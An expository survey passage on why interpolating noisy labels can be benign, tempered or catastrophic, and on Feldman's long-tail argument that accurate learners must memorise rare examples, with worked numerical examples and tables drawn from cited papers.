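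## When fitting noisy labels does not harm prediction

In practice, networks often train well past the noise level and fit every wrong label. According to a long-standing argument in statistics, this should ruin their predictions:

1. If a class of functions has limited capacity and the training set is large enough, training error is close to true risk for every function in the class at once.
2. This guarantee weakens as capacity grows, and a class that can fit any labels has no guarantee at all.
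3. A network that can interpolate random labels belongs to such a class.
4. Its zero training error is therefore no evidence that its true risk is low, so it should predict badly.

The mistake is in the final inference. The guarantee has to cover every function in the class, so a single lookup table is enough to rule out a useful one. But training picks one function, which may be much better than the worst in the class. *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* points out that the success of large networks is consistent with the classical bounds and shows only that they are looser than they could be.

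Tightening the bounds in the usual way would not help with noisy labels. Kou, Chen and colleagues (2023) note in *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer ReLU Convolutional Neural Networks* that when a share $q$ of labels is flipped at random, an interpolating network has zero training error and a true risk of at least $q$. The standard bounds work by showing that these two quantities are close, but here they differ by at least $q$. Explaining good predictions requires examining which interpolating function training produces.

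### Double descent

Linear regression is the simplest setting for studying how fitting noisy labels affects prediction. Suppose there are $n$ examples with $p$ features each, and each label is $x \cdot \beta$ plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$. If $p$ exceeds $n$, many weight settings fit the labels exactly, and gradient descent starting from zero weights finds the minimum-norm solution.

Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, worked out how well this solution predicts when $n$ and $p$ are both large. Let $\gamma = p/n$ be the number of features per example, and $r^2$ the sum of the squared true weights. For independent features of variance 1, the excess error, meaning the mean squared distance from the target function, approaches

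$$\begin{cases} \sigma^2 \, \dfrac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} & \text{if } \gamma < 1 \\[2ex] r^2\left(1 - \dfrac{1}{\gamma}\right) + \sigma^2 \, \dfrac{1}{\gamma - 1} & \text{if } \gamma > 1 \end{cases}$$

The terms with $\sigma^2$ come from the noise, and the term with $r^2$ comes from the part of the target function that the solution misses. The table gives values for $r^2 = 5\sigma^2$, in units of $\sigma^2$.

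| Features per example | Error from missed signal | Error from noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| 1 | 0 | infinite | infinite |
| 1.1 | 0.45 | 10 | 10.45 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 1 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 0.11 | 4.61 |

The harm from noise peaks at the interpolation threshold, where the model has just enough features to fit every label. For example, suppose the target function is zero everywhere, but noise gives the inputs $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 0.1)$ the labels $0.1$ and $-0.1$. A linear model with two weights can fit both labels exactly only with the weights $(0.1, -2)$. The second weight has to be large because the inputs differ by only $0.1$ in their second entry. The model therefore predicts $-2$ for the new input $(0, 1)$.

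Suppose we add a third feature, equal to $1$ for one training input and $-1$ for the other. The minimum-norm solution becomes roughly $(0, -0.005, 0.1)$. The model still fits the same noisy labels exactly, but its largest weight has fallen from 2 to 0.1.

Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) named this pattern "double descent" in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*. Test error falls, rises to a peak at the interpolation threshold and then falls again. They trained models on 10,000 MNIST digits using randomly generated features. With 10,000 features, the model fitted the training set but had no predictive ability. As more features were added, the norm of its weights shrank and its predictions improved until it beat the best smaller model. A network with one hidden layer, trained on 4,000 digits, behaved similarly. Its threshold was at about 40,000 weights,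 or one for each combination of training example and class.

In the table, the second descent never gets as low as the first. The minimum-norm solution is a weighted sum of the $n$ training inputs, so when there are $p$ equally important directions it can capture only a share $n/p$ of the target function. Extra features therefore dilute the signal as well as the noise. Interpolation is harmless only for data where extra features dilute the noise more than the signal.

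### Where the noise goes

Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, found which data do so. Inputs usually vary much more in some directions than in others. Let $\lambda_1 \geq \lambda_2 \geq \dots$ be the variances of the inputs along perpendicular directions (the eigenvalues of their covariance matrix). After setting aside the $k$ strongest directions, Bartlett and colleagues measure the size of the remainder with two effective ranks:

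$$r_k = \frac{\lambda_{k+1} + \lambda_{k+2} + \dots}{\lambda_{k+1}}, \qquad R_k = \frac{(\lambda_{k+1} + \lambda_{k+2} + \dots)^2}{\lambda_{k+1}^2 + \lambda_{k+2}^2 + \dots}$$

If the remaining variances are all equal, both ranks equal the number of remaining directions. If a few of them dominate, both are smaller. Let $k^*$ be the smallest $k$ for which $r_k \geq bn$, where $b$ is a constant. The theorem states that, up to constant factors, noise adds

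$$\sigma^2 \left( \frac{k^*}{n} + \frac{n}{R_{k^*}} \right)$$

to the expected error of the minimum-norm solution. This is both an upper and a lower bound. If $k^*$ is more than a certain fraction of $n$, the noise always costs at least a constant multiple of $\sigma^2$. The noise is therefore nearly harmless only if there are few strong directions compared with the number of examples, and many more weak ones.

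Take one strong direction with variance 1 and $N$ weak ones with equal variance $v$. Then $k^* = 1$ and $R_1 = N$, so the cost of noise is about $\sigma^2(1/n + n/N)$. With 100 examples and 10,000 weak directions, that comes to

$$\sigma^2 \left( \frac{1}{100} + \frac{100}{10{,}000} \right) = 0.02\,\sigma^2$$

With only 1,000 weak directions it would be $0.11\sigma^2$.

The model estimates the weight of the strong direction from 100 noisy examples, and averaging reduces the variance of the noise from $\sigma^2$ to $0.01\sigma^2$. Because the model fits every label exactly, the weights in the weak directions must store the noise that averaging removes. To store an error $e_i$ in the label of example $i$, the solution adds a small multiple of that example's weak entries to the weights. On the same input, all 10,000 entries match and their contributions add up to $e_i$. A new input has unrelated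 entries, so the contributions mostly cancel and leave about $e_i/\sqrt{N}$, or one hundredth of the error. A hundred of these remnants, with random signs, add up to about $0.1\sigma$, which is $0.01\sigma^2$ when squared. The same kind of interference limits associative memories, but here it has little effect on prediction.

The target function also has to survive. Tsigler and Bartlett (2020), in *Benign overfitting in ridge regression*, give bounds on how much of it is lost. If the target function depends only on the strong direction, the solution recovers about

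$$\frac{n}{n + Nv}$$

of its weight. The total variance of the weak directions, $Nv$, must therefore be small compared with $n$ times the variance of the strong one. With $v = 0.001$, the total is 10 and the solution recovers 91 percent of the correct weight. With $v = 0.1$, the total is 1,000 and it recovers only 9 percent, because the weak directions can explain the labels almost by themselves. Any part of the target function that depends on the weak directions is lost almost entirely. The method works only if the signal lies where inputs vary most.

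These requirements are hard to satisfy together, since the weak directions must be numerous but have little total variance. Bartlett and colleagues show that for a fixed distribution with infinitely many directions, very few patterns of variances satisfy both as the training set grows. If the variances are $\lambda_k = k^{-\alpha} \ln^{-\beta}(k+1)$, fitting the noise becomes harmless only when $\alpha$ is exactly 1 and $\beta$ exceeds 1. The requirements are much easier to satisfy if the number of directions is finite but grows faster than the number of examples.

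Later work measures the size of the weights in ways other than summing their squares. *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (2021) generalises the effective ranks to any norm, and *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) extends the analysis to non-Gaussian data. Whether the data are Gaussian can matter a lot, even for the well-studied solution that minimises the sum of the absolute values of the weights, so results proved for Gaussian inputs may not hold for real ones.

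### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

A method that fits noisy labels exactly can do almost no damage, some damage or unlimited damage to its predictions. *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (Mallinar, Simon and colleagues, 2022) classifies methods by what happens to their test error as the training set grows indefinitely.

| Overfitting | Squared error in regression | Error rate with $K$ equally common classes |
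|---|---|---|
| Benign | Approaches the best achievable | Approaches the Bayes error |
| Tempered | Approaches a higher but finite value | Approaches a value between the Bayes error and guessing |
| Catastrophic | Grows without limit | Approaches $1 - 1/K$, the same as guessing |

The 1-nearest-neighbour classifier is tempered. Suppose photographs of cats and dogs are easy to tell apart, but 10 percent of the training labels are flipped at random. The training photograph nearest to a new photograph of a cat will also show a cat, but its label will be wrong 10 percent of the time. The classifier therefore gets 10 percent of new photographs wrong, while the best possible rule would get none wrong. More data would supply closer neighbours, but their labels would be no more reliable. If the test labels have the same noise, the classifier errs when either the neighbour's label or the test label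 is flipped, but not both. This happens $2 \times 0.1 \times 0.9 = 18$ percent of the time, compared with a Bayes error of 10 percent.

A majority vote among several neighbours removes the problem if the number of neighbours grows slowly with the size of the training set, but the classifier then no longer interpolates. Linear regression with exactly as many independent features as examples is catastrophic, as the peak in the table shows.

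Kernel methods can fall into any of the three categories. A kernel $K(x, x')$ is a function that measures how similar two inputs are. The Gaussian kernel, for example, is $e^{-\|x-x'\|^2/w^2}$ and the Laplace kernel is $e^{-\|x-x'\|/w}$, where $w$ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. The method predicts

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i \, K(x, x_i)$$

and finds the coefficients $c_i$ by solving $n$ linear equations, one for each training label. Adding a positive number, the ridge parameter, to each example's similarity with itself makes the fit inexact. Without it, the method is equivalent to minimum-norm regression on a large or infinite set of features computed from the input, and the kernel's eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ play the part of the variances.

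Mallinar and colleagues start from an approximate formula for the test error:

$$\frac{n}{n - \sum_i L_i^2} \left( \text{missed signal} + \sigma^2 \right), \qquad L_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i + \kappa}$$

Here $L_i$ is the share of the target function that the method recovers in direction $i$. For an interpolating method, $\kappa$ takes the value that makes these shares add up to $n$. If the method recovers $n$ directions completely and the others not at all, then $\sum_i L_i^2 = n$ and the error is infinite. If instead most of the total comes from tiny shares of very many directions, the sum of squares is much smaller than $n$ and the fraction is close to 1. In the example with one strong direction and 10,000 weak ones, the sum of squares is about 2, so the fraction is about 1.02 and noise in the training labels again adds $0.02\sigma^2$ to the error.

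How quickly the eigenvalues shrink therefore determines the category. If they fall as a power law, $\lambda_i = i^{-\alpha}$ with $\alpha > 1$, the error approaches $\alpha\sigma^2$, so overfitting is tempered. For the Laplace kernel on $d$-dimensional data, $\alpha = 1 + 1/d$, so noise in the training labels adds $\sigma^2/d$ to the error however large the training set is. The eigenvalues of the Gaussian kernel fall faster than any power law, so its overfitting is catastrophic. Benign overfitting requires a slower decay than any of these power laws, and Mallinar and colleagues know of no standard kernel that has it in a fixed dimension. The formula comes from non-rigorous methods in statistical physics, but their experiments with both kernels matched its predictions.

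Very wide ReLU networks train almost like kernel methods, and for inputs on a sphere, the eigenvalues of the corresponding kernels fall at the same rate as those of the Laplace kernel. This suggests that these networks are tempered too. To check ordinary networks, Mallinar and colleagues trained ResNet image networks to tell animals from vehicles in CIFAR10, with various shares of the training labels flipped. As the training set grew, the test error levelled off above the best achievable, at a value that rose with the share of flipped labels. In their classification experiments, each additional percentage point of flipped labels seemed eventually to add about one point of test error, as it does for 1-nearest-neighbour.

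The same happened on a much easier task, in which the inputs were random points on a sphere and every correct label was 1. Networks trained to interpolate slightly noisy labels failed to learn even this constant function perfectly. Mallinar and colleagues used datasets of moderate size at most, and they leave open whether overfitting is benign on some realistic tasks.

### Learning a signal while memorising noise

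The theorems that prove benign overfitting for trained networks assume inputs with many more dimensions than there are examples. In *Benign Overfitting without Linearity*, Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett (2022) consider two clusters of points in $d$ dimensions, centred at $\mu$ and $-\mu$, with noise of variance of order 1 in each dimension. The labels give the cluster, except that an adversary may corrupt a small constant share $q$ of them. They proved that gradient descent trains a network with one hidden layer to fit every label, including the corrupted ones, while its error on new data is at most

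$$q + 2\exp\left(-\frac{n\|\mu\|^4}{Cd}\right)$$

for some constant $C$. The theorem allows any number of hidden units, which use a smoothed version of ReLU that also lets some negative input through. It requires $d$ to exceed both $n\|\mu\|^2$ and $n^2$ by a sufficient margin. In that many dimensions, the training inputs are nearly perpendicular to one another.

*Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers and Leaky ReLU Networks from KKT Conditions* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) gives a simple reason why fitting noisy labels need not harm prediction. On nearly perpendicular data, a network that satisfies the KKT conditions behaves almost like a plain average of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label. Suppose there are 100 examples in a million dimensions, 5 of them with flipped labels, with $\|\mu\| = 20$ and noise of variance 1. The sum of the label-multiplied inputs is more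 convenient to work with here than their average.

- **A new input.** The 95 correct examples each contribute about $\|\mu\|^2 = 400$ towards the right answer, and the 5 flipped ones each take away 400, leaving 36,000. The noise in the 100 examples overlaps with the noise in the new input by about $\sqrt{100 \times 1{,}000{,}000} = 10{,}000$ in total, with a random sign. The signal is more than three times as large, so the classifier is almost always right.
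- **A training input with a flipped label.** Its overlap with itself is about 1,000,000, all of it in favour of the wrong label. This easily outweighs the 36,000 from the signal, so the classifier reproduces the wrong label.

In general, a plain average memorises flipped labels if $d$ is well above $n\|\mu\|^2$ (40,000 here) and predicts well on new inputs if $d$ is well below $n\|\mu\|^4$ (16 million here). At 100 million dimensions, the noise would typically be 100,000, which is larger than the signal.

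Cao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer Convolutional Neural Networks*, found a way to follow learning and memorisation separately during training. Each of their inputs has two patches, like an image in which only one region shows the object. One patch is $\mu$ or $-\mu$, depending on the class, and the other is random noise $\xi_i$. The network applies the same sets of weights, called filters, to both patches. Every gradient step adds multiples of $\mu$ and of the training examples' noise patches, so at any time each filter is

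$$w = w_0 \pm \gamma \, \frac{\mu}{\|\mu\|^2} + \sum_i \rho_i \, \frac{\xi_i}{\|\xi_i\|^2}$$

where $w_0$ is its starting value. In this equation $\gamma$ measures how much of the signal the filter has learned, not the ratio of features to examples, and $\rho_i$ measures how strongly the filter has memorised the noise in example $i$.

Cao and colleagues used correct labels and units that raise the output of a ReLU to a power $a$ greater than 2. Let SNR be the length of $\mu$ divided by the typical length of a noise patch. If $n \cdot \mathrm{SNR}^a$ is large enough, the network learns the signal and the $\rho_i$ remain about as small as random starting weights make them. If $n \cdot \mathrm{SNR}^a$ is too small, the network fits the training set by memorising noise and fails on new inputs. The network hardly memorises at all when it predicts well, so the result doesn't show that memorising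 is harmless. The theorem also requires inputs with very many dimensions. For $a = 3$, the number of dimensions must exceed roughly the fourth power of the product of the number of examples and the number of filters.

Kou and colleagues extended the analysis to ordinary ReLU units and randomly flipped labels, which a network can fit only by memorising. Let $\sigma_p^2$ be the variance of each entry in the noise patch. If $n\|\mu\|^4$ is above a constant multiple of $\sigma_p^4 d$, the trained network's test error is close to the flip rate $q$, the lowest possible. If $n\|\mu\|^4$ is below another constant multiple of $\sigma_p^4 d$, the test error is at least $q + 0.1$, even though the network fits the training set equally well. Both results need conditions similar to those for the two clusters. The dimension must be large compared with $n^2$ and $n\|\mu\|^2/\sigma_p^2$, and the flip rate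 must be below a small constant.

Flipped labels could in principle stop the network from learning the signal, since each one pushes $\gamma$ in the wrong direction. Kou and colleagues prove that the loss falls at about the same rate on all examples, so the correctly labelled majority always outweighs the few flipped labels in the gradient. The ratio of $\gamma$ to the sum of the positive $\rho_i$ stays at about $\|\mu\|^2/(\sigma_p^2 d)$, up to constant factors, throughout training and in every filter. In this model, every filter learns the signal and memorises the training examples at the same time, but along different directions, so anyone who knew $\mu$ and the noise patches could separate the two exactly.

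In simulations, Kou and colleagues trained ten filters on 20 examples with a label-flip rate of 10 percent. The training loss was always below 0.01, while the test error depended on the dimension and the strength of the signal. With 100 dimensions and $\|\mu\| = 5$, the test error reached 10 percent, the best achievable value. The theorem would need $20^2 = 400$ dimensions even with a constant of 1, so its conditions are probably stricter than necessary.

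They are still very far from ordinary image data. For CIFAR10, $n^2$ is 2.5 billion, but an image has only 3,072 pixel values. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026) notes that almost all results on benign overfitting in neural networks need dimensions well above the number of examples, and argues that a fixed dimension is often more realistic. The theorems don't conflict with Mallinar and colleagues' experiments, because those experiments kept the dimension fixed while adding data.

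*What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026) describes a learner that separates storage from prediction completely. Each input consists of a feature $Z$ that matters for the label and $d$ irrelevant random bits. The learner returns the stored label if the input appeared in the training set, and otherwise the most common label among training examples with the same $Z$. With 1,000 examples and 40 random bits, the chance that any two training inputs have the same bits is less than one in a million, so the learner can store every label, and a new input will almost never match a stored one. As the number of examples grows, with enough random bits to keep inputs distinct, the learner stores essentially all the label noise and its error still approaches the best achievable. In the paper's running example, its predictions expressed only 0.007 bits of noise, and its error was 0.001 above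 the best achievable.

The term "benign" concerns only average error on fresh inputs. This learner will still give the wrong label to an exact copy of a mislabelled training photograph, and a network may also mislabel a near copy. If the inputs people submit often resemble training examples, memorised errors will do more harm than the theorems imply.

### Whether regularisation still helps

Even where interpolation does little harm, a model that does not fit the noise may predict better. Ridge regression gives up an exact fit by penalising the sum of the squared weights. Hastie and colleagues show that with independent features of equal variance, ridge regression with the best penalty always predicts better than the minimum-norm solution. For $r^2 = 5\sigma^2$, the best penalty lowers the excess error at two features per example from $3.5\sigma^2$ to about $3.1\sigma^2$. At the interpolation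 threshold, the error falls from infinity to about $1.8\sigma^2$, so the peak in double descent is a result of not regularising.

The objection is weaker when the signal lies in a few strong directions. Hastie and colleagues studied features that are all noisy measurements of a few hidden variables, and found that with enough features the best penalty shrinks to zero. This happens because the weak directions already act as a penalty. With one strong direction, interpolation multiplies the signal's weight by $n/(n+Nv)$, as a ridge penalty of $Nv$ would without the weak directions. Tsigler and Bartlett prove that when the weak directions have enough total variance, adding a positive penalty no larger than that total changes their error bounds by at most a constant factor.

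The built-in penalty can even be too strong. With 100 examples and 10,000 weak directions of variance 0.01, the penalty is 100 and halves the signal's weight, which leaves a quarter of the signal's variance as error. Adding an explicit penalty of $-50$ would reduce this error to about a ninth of the signal's variance, but would raise the error due to noise in the weak directions from about $0.01\sigma^2$ to $0.04\sigma^2$. This helps overall if the signal is strong, and Tsigler and Bartlett show that negative penalties can help in such cases.

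For ordinary networks the objection largely holds. Mallinar and colleagues found that stopping training early brought ResNets close to benign on a task of telling the digits 0 and 1 apart in photographs, even with many flipped labels, while the same kind of network trained to interpolation was tempered. Kernel methods that would otherwise be tempered or catastrophic are likewise benign with a fixed positive ridge parameter. In these cases fitting the noise only harms prediction. However, *Is Memorization Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) finds that memorisation is necessary for the best accuracy when there is almost no noise, though overfitting is harmful when there is a lot.

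## When accurate prediction requires memorising rare examples

If a training set contains little label noise, an unusual example is probably labelled correctly, and it may be the only evidence a learner has about similar inputs it sees later. Feldman used this observation to prove that for some kinds of data, no learner can get close to the best achievable accuracy without memorising labels. Many of the labels it has to memorise turn out to be useless.

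### The long-tail argument

The argument has four premises:

1. Data fall into many subgroups. Photographs of birds, for example, differ by species, angle and background. A learner cannot label a subgroup reliably until it has seen an example from it.
2. The frequencies of the subgroups have a long tail. A few subgroups are common, and a great many rare ones together make up a sizeable share of the data.
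3. Many subgroups therefore appear exactly once in a training set of $n$ examples.
4. The learner cannot tell which of these single examples are useful. Some come from subgroups with a frequency of around $1/n$, which are likely to come up again. Others are outliers from subgroups so rare that they will almost never recur, or are simply mislabelled.

A learner that refuses to memorise the useless single examples will therefore miss the useful ones too, so the most accurate learner memorises both.

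In Feldman's basic model, each of $N$ subgroups gets a frequency drawn at random from a list, and the frequencies are then rescaled to add up to 1. All labels are correct. Let $\mathrm{opt}$ be the lowest expected error that any learner could achieve with the same amount of data. Feldman proves that every learner $A$ satisfies

$$\mathrm{err}(A) \; \geq \; \mathrm{opt} + \tau_1 \cdot \mathbb{E}[\text{number of single examples that } A \text{ gets wrong}]$$

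$$\tau_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\alpha^2 (1-\alpha)^{n-1}\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\alpha (1-\alpha)^{n-1}\right]}$$

where $\alpha$ is the frequency of a randomly chosen subgroup. A subgroup with frequency $\alpha$ appears exactly once with probability $n\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}$, so $\tau_1$ is the average frequency of the subgroups that have appeared once. It is also the probability that the next input comes from the same subgroup as a given single example.

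In a simplified version of one of Feldman's cases, there are 1,000 training examples and two possible labels. Half of the data comes from 500 subgroups and the other half from 500,000 much rarer ones.

| | Rare subgroups | Extremely rare subgroups |
|---|---|---|
| Number of subgroups | 500 | 500,000 |
| Frequency of each | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Expected number that appear once | 184 | 500 |
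| Error avoided by memorising them instead of guessing | 9.2 points | 0.025 points |

The 684 subgroups that appear once have an average frequency of $\tau_1 \approx 0.00027$. A learner that guesses their labels gets about 342 wrong, which adds $342 \times 0.00027$, or 9.2 percentage points, to its error. Given the frequencies, it could ignore 500 of these examples with almost no increase in error. Without the frequencies, it has to store all 684 labels to be sure of having the 184 that substantially reduce its error.

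Feldman also calculates the added error for a Zipf distribution, in which the $i$-th most common subgroup has a frequency proportional to $1/i$. With 50,000 subgroups and 50,000 examples, about 17 percent of the examples are the only one from their subgroup, and $\tau_1$ is about $0.47/n$. If there are ten equally common labels, guessing is wrong 90 percent of the time. Guessing on these single examples therefore adds about $0.17 \times 0.9 \times 0.47$, or 7 percentage points, to the best achievable error of 15 percent.

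The bound is about fitting the training examples. It implies a high memorisation score for an example only if the rest of the data does not reveal that example's label, because the learner must then train on the example to get its label right.

Some label noise does not change the conclusion. If a random label replaces the correct one 20 percent of the time, the label on a subgroup's only example is still the most likely to be correct, and ignoring it adds at least 80 percent as much error as it would without noise. In a well-represented subgroup, however, the other examples reveal the correct label, so memorising a wrong one is unnecessary and may do harm.

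Real photographs never repeat exactly, so memorising one helps only if it changes predictions for the rest of its subgroup. Feldman multiplies the added error from not memorising by the strength of this effect. The effect is at full strength for a 1-nearest-neighbour classifier when the subgroups form well-separated clusters, and close to full strength for some linear classifiers when the inputs have many more dimensions than there are examples.

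### Objections to the premises

Real subgroups are less separate than the first premise suggests. A dog of a rare breed still looks like a dog, so a network may label it correctly without having seen the breed. Feldman's bound accounts for this, since the error added by not memorising an example shrinks as its label becomes easier to predict from the rest of the data. The number of examples a learner must memorise therefore depends partly on how well it generalises. Feldman also notes that the subgroups need not match human categories, because they arise from the representation the learner uses.

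A long tail alone does not make memorisation valuable. Feldman proves that if no subgroup has a frequency near $1/n$, ignoring the single examples barely reduces accuracy, however many there are. If we replaced the 500 rare subgroups in the table with a few common ones, the training set would still contain about 500 single examples, but none would be worth memorising. Object frequencies have a long tail in SUN, a collection of labelled scenes, as do label frequencies in datasets with more than 10,000 labels. However, nobody can directly observe the frequencies of subgroups that exist only in a learner's representation. According to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), it is unclear how far the results extend to more typical datasets.

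The third premise depends on the size of the training set. If $N$ subgroups are equally common, a sample of around $N \log N$ examples will probably contain several from each. The need to memorise therefore comes from learning the target function from a particular amount of data, not from the function itself.

The fourth premise is the most doubtful, because a learner may have clues about which examples are useless. A photograph may be too blurred to show anything, or its label may be implausible. The model rules out such clues by making frequencies independent of everything else. Feldman's theorem also does not apply when label noise is so heavy that a single example's label is no longer the one most likely to be correct. Feldman argues, however, that standard benchmarks have little noise and that most of it affects examples that are hard anyway.

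### Removing memorised examples

Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang tested the argument on image datasets in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*. To estimate memorisation scores, they trained 4,000 networks on MNIST, 4,000 on CIFAR-100 and 2,000 on ImageNet, each on a random 70 percent of the training set.

About 32 percent of ImageNet's training images had an estimated memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing them and retraining lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 points for removing the same number of random images. The memorised images therefore contributed more to test accuracy than random ones, even though some were mislabelled. But this does not show that the network needed to memorise them, since an unusual photograph may also contain features that help the network classify many other images.

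Feldman and Zhang therefore looked for memorised training images that helped networks classify particular test images. They measured a training image's influence in the same way as its memorisation, but on a test image instead of the training image itself. They kept pairs from the same class in which the training image had a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and an influence of at least 0.15 on the test image.

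| Dataset | Pairs | Test images in the pairs | Share of the test set | Test images influenced by only one training image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 35 | 33 | 0.33% | 31 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,015 | 888 | 8.88% | 774 |
| ImageNet | 1,641 | 1,462 | 2.92% | 1,298 |

The CIFAR-100 training images in these pairs made up at most 2 percent of the training set. Removing them lowered test accuracy from 76.06 to 73.52 percent. The 888 test images in the pairs accounted for 2.38 of the 2.54 points lost, so the removed images had contributed little to accuracy on the rest of the test set. This result matches the long-tail argument's prediction and supports the argument more strongly than the first removal experiment did.

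Some of the pairs are artefacts, though. When the influence was above 0.4, the two images were almost always near-duplicates or from the same series of photographs. More than 80 percent of the pairs had a lower influence, and most of these were similar but unrelated photographs.

Most memorised images did not measurably help the network classify test images. On CIFAR-100, 18,099 training images had memorisation scores above 0.25, but at most 1,015 of them had a large influence on any test image. Usynin and colleagues make the same point about rare examples in general. However, the CIFAR-100 experiment probably missed some useful memorisation, because the test set had only 10,000 images and many rare subgroups in the training set would have had no counterpart in it.

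Other removal experiments are harder to reconcile. *On information captured by neural networks* (2023) reports that removing highly memorised examples lowered accuracy substantially, while in some cases removing up to 90 percent of the uninformative examples did not lower it. *Scaling Up Influence Functions* (2021) found the opposite on ImageNet, using an approximate measure of each example's influence on the model's prediction for that example. Removing the examples with the lowest values hurt a ResNet50's performance more than removing the same number with the highest values.

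The different measures may explain part of the conflict. Redundancy may explain more of it, because *On information captured by neural networks* also found that some uninformative examples became highly informative once others were removed. A typical photograph of a cat can be spared only while enough similar ones remain, so removing typical examples in bulk can do more damage than one would expect from their individual scores.

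Evidence for the long-tail theory comes from language as well as images. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) describes itself as the first empirical test of the theory on language tasks, and Lukasik and colleagues report that studies of language datasets have confirmed the theory.

### Storing irrelevant details

A label takes only a few bits to store, but Brown and colleagues constructed tasks in which an accurate learner has to store nearly all the information in many individual training examples, including details irrelevant to the label.

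In one task, each subgroup fixes the values of a few bits of the input, and the remaining bits are random. The label is the name of the subgroup. Suppose each input has 10,000 bits and each subgroup fixes 600 of them. Two examples from the same subgroup agree on the 600 fixed bits and about half of the other 9,400, for a total of about 5,300. Two examples from different subgroups agree on about 5,000, typically give or take 50. A learner that stores one example from each of 1,000 subgroups can therefore label a new input by finding the closest stored example, and will be wrong less than 1 percent of the time.

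The 9,400 random bits are irrelevant, but nobody can tell from a single example which bits they are. If the learner kept only half the positions to save space, it would lose about 300 of the 600 that matter, and its error would rise to roughly 17 percent.

Brown and colleagues prove that better compression doesn't avoid the need to memorise. Any learner whose error is within a small constant of the best achievable must store an amount of information about its sample proportional to $nd$, the total number of bits in $n$ examples of $d$ bits each. This amount excludes anything predictable from the distribution alone. The result holds even without a long tail, because if there are as many equally common subgroups as examples, about 37 percent of the examples are the only one from their subgroup.

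Brown and colleagues' other task resembles predicting the next word. Each subgroup has a hidden string of random bits. A training example gives the beginning of that string, cut off at a random point and with some bits flipped by noise, and its label is the next bit. A new input may stop at any earlier point, so the learner must be able to predict the next bit from each of those points. They prove that a learner with close to the best achievable accuracy must store almost every bit of the examples that are the only ones from their subgroup.

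They also showed that such information can be easy to extract. They trained logistic regression and neural network classifiers on synthetic data from the first task, then attacked them using only their responses to queries. On average, the attacks recovered over 97 percent of the bits in the single examples.

The proofs assume that subgroups are independent, which Brown and colleagues call a significant simplification for images or language. They expect weaker versions of the results to hold as long as examples mix useful and irrelevant details and the learner cannot tell them apart. A learner that already knew the distribution would not need to store anything from the sample, so knowledge from other sources may reduce how much a learner must memorise.

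### How more data reduces the requirement

A second example from the same subgroup helps identify the irrelevant bits, because any bit that differs between the two examples cannot be one of the subgroup's fixed bits. In *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*, Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025) worked out how quickly the amount of memorisation required falls as the number of examples grows. They simplified the problem to distinguishing members of one cluster from background data, given $n$ examples of the cluster.

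With $n$ examples, the learner in the task with fixed bits must memorise about $d/2^{2n}$ bits, ignoring logarithmic factors, as long as $n$ is at most about $\log d$. For a Gaussian cluster in $d$ dimensions, whose centre is just far enough from the background for one example to suffice, the learner must memorise at least about $d/n$ bits. Simple algorithms come close to this minimum for $n$ up to about $\sqrt{d}$. Going from one example to five therefore cuts the requirement by a factor of about 256 in the first task, but only about 5 in the second.

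The proof uses the fact that two members of a cluster have little in common. To classify a new member correctly, the model must contain some minimum amount of information about it, which must all come from the training examples. If at most a fraction $\rho$ of the model's information about those examples is also information about a new member, the model must contain at least about $1/\rho$ bits about the examples. For a single Gaussian example, $\rho$ is around $1/d$, which gives the requirement of $d$ bits. The final step subtracts the model's information about the cluster itself, since that counts as learning.

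In a mixture of many clusters, those with fewer training examples contribute more to the total amount memorised. For these problems, Feldman and colleagues conclude that more data is the only way to reduce memorisation without losing accuracy. The additional examples must be different, because exact copies share the irrelevant details too. This is consistent with the finding that language models reproduce duplicated text more often.

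### Combining memorised features

Memorised content can also help with inputs that resemble no single training example. Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025), in *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, studied linear regression on inputs that each contain a few features from a very large set of mostly rare features.

Suppose a model has learned from many examples that one common feature adds 2 to the label and another adds 3. If one noiseless training example contains both of these and a rare feature, and its label is 9, the rare feature must add 4. The model may learn from another example in the same way that a different rare feature adds 1. It can then predict that the two rare features together add 5, even though they never occurred together in training.

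Zhou and colleagues prove that the minimum-norm solution recovers most of the rare features in the training set, as long as most examples contain at most one rare feature. With label noise of variance $\sigma^2$, each rare feature seen only once adds an error of about $\sigma^2$, up to a logarithmic factor. In the standard examples of benign overfitting, the minimum-norm solution loses low-variance signals. Rare features also have low variance, but the solution can recover them because each has its full effect in the few examples that contain it, rather than a tiny effect in every example.

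They then trained four image networks to add up the labels of three pictures. Most pictures were handwritten digits, but ten were characters from Omniglot, a different collection. Each character had a label from 0 to 9 and appeared in only one training example. Every test example contained two of these characters, a combination that never occurred in training. Three of the networks processed each picture separately before combining the results, while the fourth mixed the pictures from its first layer onward. They used strong weight decay to prevent memorisation.

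| Network | Test loss without weight decay | Test loss with weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Separate, outputs added | 0.18 | 2.87 |
| Separate, combined by a linear layer | 0.17 | 1.55 |
| Separate, combined by a two-layer network | 0.14 | 0.64 |
| Pictures mixed from the start | 22.97 | 23.65 |

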